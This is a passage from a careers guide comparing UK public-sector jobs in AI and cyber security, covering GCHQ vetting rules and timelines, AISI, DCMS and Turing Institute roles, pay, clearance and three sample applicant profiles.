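Candidates may still reasonably worry about how vetting officers will judge an unfamiliar background. The Institute for Government cites a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which found that most vetting officers were white, middle-aged men whose own experiences shaped their approach. UKSV has since published videos and guidance on subjects such as ethnicity, sexuality and gender identity, and GCHQ has committed its vetting team to equality and inclusion.

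### Drugs

Applicants must stop taking illegal drugs before they apply. GCHQ says its ban starts when they submit the form, but said in the architect advert that it starts when they begin the application. The earlier date is safer to go by. The ban covers misuse of prescribed medicines and drugs that are illegal in the UK but legal in another country, so an applicant cannot use cannabis on a trip to Canada. GCHQ may ask for a drug test.

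Applicants must declare past drug use when GCHQ asks about it. GCHQ does not say that past use leads to automatic refusal, or how long ago the drug use should have been. A criminal record does not necessarily rule an applicant out, and GCHQ considers each case individually.

### Refusals and appeals

If GCHQ refuses an applicant DV, they lose the job offer and cannot appeal against the decision. They can, however, appeal about the process, for example if they think something went wrong with it. GCHQ does not give feedback on vetting, for reasons of national security.

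New applicants to GCHQ should not count on being able to appeal a vetting decision, although general guides can suggest otherwise. Government bodies that make vetting decisions must have an internal appeal process, but UK Security Vetting describes it as being for existing employees and contractors. If their internal appeal fails, they have 28 days to tell the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel that they intend to appeal to it.

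According to the *DV* guidance pack, if a civil servant who already holds a clearance is refused DV, the refusal can lead to a review of whether they should keep it. That is no reason to hide anything, but someone whose current job depends on SC may want to think about likely problems before applying.

It is hard to say how often applicants fail. In April 2026 an MP asked how many people the government had approved or refused for DV in 2025. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), described only in general terms how rigorously officials assess applications.

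### How long it takes

The best estimate for GCHQ is its own range of six to nine months for the whole process. The published figures on DV alone mostly come from UKSV, so they may not reflect how quickly GCHQ works. UKSV aimed to complete 85 per cent of DV cases within 95 days, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV completed only 7 per cent of cases within 95 days in April 2022, and 54 per cent that November.

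UKSV's performance has since improved. *Defence* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records that in April 2026 Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, said UKSV was meeting its targets, but he declined to publish detailed figures. DV can still take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government, and HMGCC's *Application process* gives four to six months for vetting to the highest level.

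The table applies GCHQ's range to someone who applied for the architect post on the closing date. The conditional offer dates are estimates that assume vetting takes four months in the faster case and six in the slower one, as at HMGCC. The last row is for someone who has to give three months' notice.

| Stage | Six-month process | Nine-month process |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 16 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
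| Conditional offer | Mid-September 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
| Final offer | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-April 2027 |
| First day, after three months' notice | Mid-April 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |

GCHQ advises applicants to keep their current job until they have the final offer. Resigning on a conditional offer is risky because vetting can still end in refusal. People on fixed-term contracts need to plan for slow vetting, and it makes sense for all applicants to keep applying for other jobs.

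Applicants also have to be discreet about applying. GCHQ told candidates for the architect post to discuss their application only with their partner or a close family member, and it tells all applicants not to post about their vetting on social media. That rules out asking for advice in an online forum or telling colleagues about the offer. Applicants should ask their vetting officer what they can tell referees.

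Applicants can gather their documents before the DV interview. UKSV may ask for identity documents, payslips, details of loans and mortgages, and three months of bank and credit card statements. Late documents are likely to delay the clearance.

### After joining

DV continues to affect staff after they join. Government policy requires a formal review at least every seven years, with a new questionnaire, another look at finances and another interview. GCHQ says staff are responsible for maintaining their clearance. It also tells them which countries they should not visit, and this advice may still apply after they leave GCHQ.

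Some people receive clearance with conditions. Under the government's general guidance, officers who have identified a possible risk can arrange an earlier review of that risk alone, usually after 18 months to two years. They can also restrict the clearance to prevent a conflict of interest.

These rules may change. In April 2026 the government announced a review of the vetting system, chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, following the case of Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) says the review aims to learn lessons from that case and about the system. Ministers promised to publish a summary of Fulford's findings and recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The transfer of security vetting to a new agency could also change the rules, so applicants should check GCHQ's current requirements just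 before they apply.

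## How the route compares with AISI and other government jobs

Until July 2026, the ministry DSIT ran cyber security policy and most AI policy, and AISI was part of it. Andy Burnham broke DSIT up in his first days as prime minister. The jobs that compete with the NCSC's are now in several departments, and some adverts and web pages still use the old names.

### Who is responsible for what since July 2026

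AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July. Burnham also created the AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy, within the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also includes Number 10. A new OneGov Delivery Agency will take over security vetting. This should matter more to people applying to AISI and the departments than to GCHQ applicants, since GCHQ appears to do its own vetting.

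Cyber security policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), though the Cabinet Office's summary left this out. Rod Latham, the government's director for cyber security, confirmed the team's move in September in DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) and called the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill "our" bill. DCMS is therefore the place to look for work on that law.

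On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the bill meant to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026), which is usually one of the last stages. But the AI amendment also needs secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry, so officials will have work to do on it long after the bill passes. Ministers also plan to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, about a year late (Martin, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, 2026). The plan could change which teams are recruiting.

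Some people in the industry think the new structure separates subjects that belong together. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether AI and cyber policy can stay coordinated, given how much AISI and the NCSC rely on each other. The two bodies' work on the Zero Energy results in December suggests they still cooperate well. The disruption to ordinary policy work may have been worse. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), a consultant said he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

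AISI's careers page still described the institute as part of DSIT on 23 November. Anyone with an offer from AISI should ask which department will employ them and whether the pay and leave terms will change.

### Subject matter and access to models

AISI's model testing overlaps with the NCSC's work mainly in cyber security. AISI's *Cyber Security Researcher* post from April 2026 involved designing ways to measure models' hacking ability and adding new cyber ranges to AISI's tests. Someone in that job would produce the kind of result that an NCSC adviser then has to explain to hospitals and companies.

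AISI gives its staff access to several frontier models before release. NCSC staff may see some of these models when they help with cyber testing, but AISI is the better choice for a researcher who wants to work on unreleased models most weeks. AISI also covers a wider range of subjects. For example, its Societal Impacts team runs large experiments on whether AI can change what people believe and do.

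### Nationality and clearance

GCHQ accepts only British citizens, and all its recruits go through Developed Vetting (DV). AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, which admit many Commonwealth and Irish citizens and EU citizens with settled status.

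Clearance at AISI depends on the post. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a research advert that closed on 30 September 2026, required only the basic checks, with a strong preference for people who could get a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). A few posts need more, and a 2025 advert in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* asked for Security Check (SC) and a willingness to go through DV. AISI says CTC and SC usually need at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten.

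### Pay

AISI pays junior technical staff more than the NCSC does. Its red team advert listed five levels, from £65,000–£75,000 at Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7. A Senior AI Technologist at the NCSC in London would get £57,091 with the smallest skills payment, though a large one could raise their pay above AISI's Level 3.

The pension narrows the pay gap a little, because AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary and much of its technical pay is an allowance on top of the base. At Level 4, total pay is £85,000–£95,000 but the base is £47,355, so AISI contributes about £13,700. GCHQ contributes £16,153 for a Cyber Consultant on £55,758.

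Policy staff at AISI get no such premium. Three adverts from 2026 give an idea of the work and pay:

- AISI's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* (February) offered £40,415–£48,620 and was the most junior of the three.
- AISI's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* (July) offered £44,620–£52,090 for running research projects in the Societal Impacts team and briefing officials on the findings. It needed only baseline checks.
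- AISI's *Strategy Lead* (March) offered £54,415–£64,995, needed SC, and came without visa sponsorship.

AISI expected new entrants to start at the bottom of the Strategy Lead range, which is slightly less than a Cyber Consultant's starting salary in Manchester and £7,593 less than in London. AISI's London staff may start higher, which candidates can ask about. Pay is therefore a poor reason for a policy specialist to prefer AISI.

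### Hiring and location

AISI's selection process is usually shorter than GCHQ's and has no long vetting stage for most posts. Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, then face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that the specialists it wanted were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), it responded by letting AISI hire a small number of specialists without open competition, on condition that AISI interviewed them properly and reported back. The Commission later expanded the scheme. These exceptions last for a fixed period, so anyone hired this way will want to ask what happens when it ends.

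AISI's policy interviews are closer to ordinary civil service practice. Its careers page says it doesn't require rigid answer formats such as STAR (situation, task, action, result), but it told Strategy Lead candidates to prepare STAR examples. They also had to write a two-page ministerial briefing. AISI encouraged them to use AI for it and planned to ask which model and prompts they had used. GCHQ prohibits using AI in written exercises.

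AISI had few vacancies in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October its job board listed eight opportunities, but four were expressions of interest rather than vacancies. The vacancies included an Alignment Red Team researcher and a lead for work on the risks of AI agents. By 23 November AISI's careers page stated that there were no open technical roles, directly above a vacancy for a workplace technology engineer. The list may have failed to load, so applicants may want to check the job board as well. Researchers may also want to register an interest before a vacancy appears, especially as AISI can fill some posts without advertising them.

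Staff can work in London or, for some posts, in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford. The Strategy Lead had to spend 40 to 60 per cent of their time in the office, compared with 80 per cent for the NCSC's AI technologists.

### Closeness to ministers

AISI offers the more direct route to ministers. Its Strategy Lead was to be responsible for all AI security advice to ministers that involved more than one AISI team, and to solve policy problems that held up AISI's research. Recent examples included reform of the Computer Misuse Act, the law against hacking. An NCSC consultant may well influence ministers too, but more often through a regulator or the department writing a bill.

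AISI's position partly reflects the people who have led it. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government had not yet named a new adviser to the prime minister at that point. AISI was seeking expressions of interest for a research director in October, and its careers page listed its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Yarin Gal, as former staff. Candidates may want to ask who will lead their team and whether its priorities are likely to change.

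### Publication, public profile and later careers

Many NCSC authors withhold their surnames, but Peter Haigh, Dave Chismon and Jessica Knight have appeared under their full names. New recruits can't know which group they will be in, but they can ask at interview whether people in the team they would join publish, and under what name.

AISI is more open than the NCSC and GCHQ. In a job advert, it named the leaders of its Misuse Red Team, Eric Winsor and Xander Davies, and listed subjects on which the team had published, such as data poisoning and attacks on AI agents. It also funds conference travel. It still shares some findings privately with AI companies and officials.

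This difference can affect later jobs. AISI's red team was looking for people with peer-reviewed papers at leading machine learning conferences, which five years of classified research may not produce. A researcher who hopes to move from the NCSC to AISI or a university would benefit from publishing before joining the NCSC.

Senior NCSC staff have moved on to prominent jobs. Ian Levy, its former technical director, went to Amazon, and Lindy Cameron, a former chief executive, became British High Commissioner to India. But both were already public figures, so their careers are weak evidence of the prospects of an analyst whose best work is secret.

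Having held DV helps with some jobs. GCHQ preferred candidates with an existing clearance for its International Technical Director post, and some research posts outside GCHQ require DV. But people can't keep a clearance without an employer to sponsor it, and a new employer may want further checks. Most AISI posts don't need clearance as high as DV.

Moving from GCHQ to a department can also be more complicated than moving between departments. GCHQ is exempt from the civil service recruitment rules in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, so the Civil Service Commission does not regulate its adverts. GCHQ staff can apply for any vacancy open to the public, including posts like the Strategy Lead. It is less clear whether they count as existing civil servants for vacancies closed to outsiders, or for loans between departments. AISI's Strategy Lead advert offered loans to civil servants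 but did not mention GCHQ. Staff would need to ask the hiring department whether they are eligible, and GCHQ whether they could return.

### Other government routes

Of these routes, the AI Taskforce is probably the closest to the prime minister and the hardest to apply for. Ollie Ilott leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). It does not seem to have advertised posts publicly, and may be filling them with officials already working on AI. The nearest adverts in 2026 were for other kinds of work. In June, Number 10's data science team (10DS) offered £73,690–£107,302 in its advert *No10 AI Engineer*. In July, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

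DCMS is a better prospect for most policy specialists. Before the reorganisation, when the team now at DCMS was part of DSIT, it advertised for a *Policy Advisor* on international cyber standards at £44,620–£52,090. The role is close to the work that turned the 2023 guidelines into an ETSI standard. In June DSIT also sought a senior adviser on critical suppliers to help shape what it called one of the UK's most significant cyber security reforms.

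DCMS kept recruiting after the move, including for two roles in August 2026. The *Internet Resilience Policy Adviser* works with the NCSC on weaknesses in the internet's core infrastructure. The *Deputy Director Cyber Resilience and Growth* runs three teams, one of which is responsible for "securing technologies". An applicant interested in AI could ask whether that team has taken on the AI code of practice.

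Other teams protect the government's own systems. A 2025 advert for a *Senior Cyber Advisor (Assurance)* in the Cyber Directorate describes the directorate's work as setting security standards for the public sector, checking whether departments meet them and leading the response to incidents. The same year, GDS (the Government Digital Service, now in DCMS) wanted a policy adviser to improve security among the government's largest suppliers. These jobs suit someone who would rather make departments use AI safely than write rules for companies.

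MI6 and the National Cyber Force are further from policy. The National Cyber Force, a partnership between defence and the intelligence agencies, carries out cyber operations against hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Staff at both may use AI or study how adversaries use it, but neither is a natural choice for someone who wants to write public guidance or law.

Researchers can also work at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. Its Offensive Security Unit is part of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government initiative involving universities, companies and officials. In June 2026 the institute advertised a two-year post in the unit, with a salary of £45,505–£51,465, for a researcher to test how AI could help attackers. The institute gave more weight to experience of offensive security than to deep knowledge of machine learning, and accepted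 technical reports, open-source tools or a record in hacking competitions in place of academic papers.

Applicants for that post had to be eligible for DV and give their nationality at birth, place of birth and where they had lived for the past ten years. The institute warned that its partners' restrictions could rule people out on such grounds. Other posts require less clearance. For example, the Alan Turing Institute required SC for a 12-month post in August. At the start of December it was also recruiting a defence and security researcher to work on AI for space, with applications closing on 7 December, and a policy and public affairs manager at £57,000–£61,000, with applications closing on 13 December.

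### The main routes side by side

The salaries in the table come from 2026 adverts. The NCSC figures leave out skills payments and the £6,250 London allowance.

| Route | Who can apply | Clearance | Advertised salary | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, technical | British citizens | DV | £37,892–£71,889 | Security work informed by secret intelligence |
| NCSC, policy-facing | British citizens | DV | £45,841–£55,758 | Direct work with regulators and industry |
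| AISI, technical | Almost all nationalities | Varies, often CTC or less | £65,000–£145,000 | Unreleased models and freedom to publish |
| AISI, policy | Civil service nationality rules | Baseline checks to SC | £40,415–£64,995 | Advising ministers |
| DCMS cyber policy | Civil service nationality rules | Depends on the post | £44,620–£52,090 (standards adviser) | Writing cyber law and standards |
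| Turing, AI security laboratory | Depends on partners' restrictions | DV eligibility | £45,505–£51,465 | Research on AI-enabled attacks |

### Three applicants

The NCSC's entry-level AI Technologist post would suit a British computer science graduate who has always lived in the UK and has built a small tool that tests chatbots for prompt injection, because GCHQ accepts personal projects as evidence. The post pays £44,142 in London before any skills payment. AISI's lowest technical salary is over £20,000 higher. Its red team was open to junior applicants, but a graduate without research experience would be competing against people with published papers.

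The last NCSC campaign closed in September, and the next could take six to nine months from application to final offer. The graduate should set up job alerts with both bodies and take another job in the meantime. They should also release the tool under their own name now, since they may not be able to put their name to later work. If they find they prefer organising research to doing it, they could consider a role like AISI's Strategy & Delivery Adviser, which was open to people with a range of backgrounds and experience.

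**An EU citizen with settled status and a doctorate in machine learning** can't work for GCHQ. AISI is the obvious choice because it can hire them for technical posts, and several years in the UK should be enough for CTC or SC clearance. Their level would depend on experience, but even Level 3 pays at least £65,000. They can also apply for policy posts at AISI, including those that need SC, such as the Strategy Lead.

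The researcher is unlikely to get one of the Turing's DV posts because of the questions about nationality and birthplace, but may be able to get an SC post. If they later become a British citizen, they could apply to GCHQ without giving up their first nationality. They would then have to decide whether the NCSC's work was worth a probable pay cut and fewer publications.

GCHQ usually wants seven years of UK residence in the last ten, so a British policy analyst who spent four of those years abroad would be one year short. The wait depends on when they were away. If the four years abroad came at the start of the ten-year period, they would qualify after one more year in the UK. If they have only just come home, they would need seven more years. They should ask GCHQ whether it would make an exception before planning around either date.

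The analyst can apply to AISI and DCMS without waiting for that answer. Two years back in the UK would normally be enough for SC, so a post like the Strategy Lead would be realistic if they have advised ministers or senior officials. If they have worked with regulators or technical standards, DCMS may be the better choice, because its officials will work on the rules that follow the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The analyst would also deal with the NCSC regularly at DCMS, and could apply there later with relevant experience and a longer record of UK residence.
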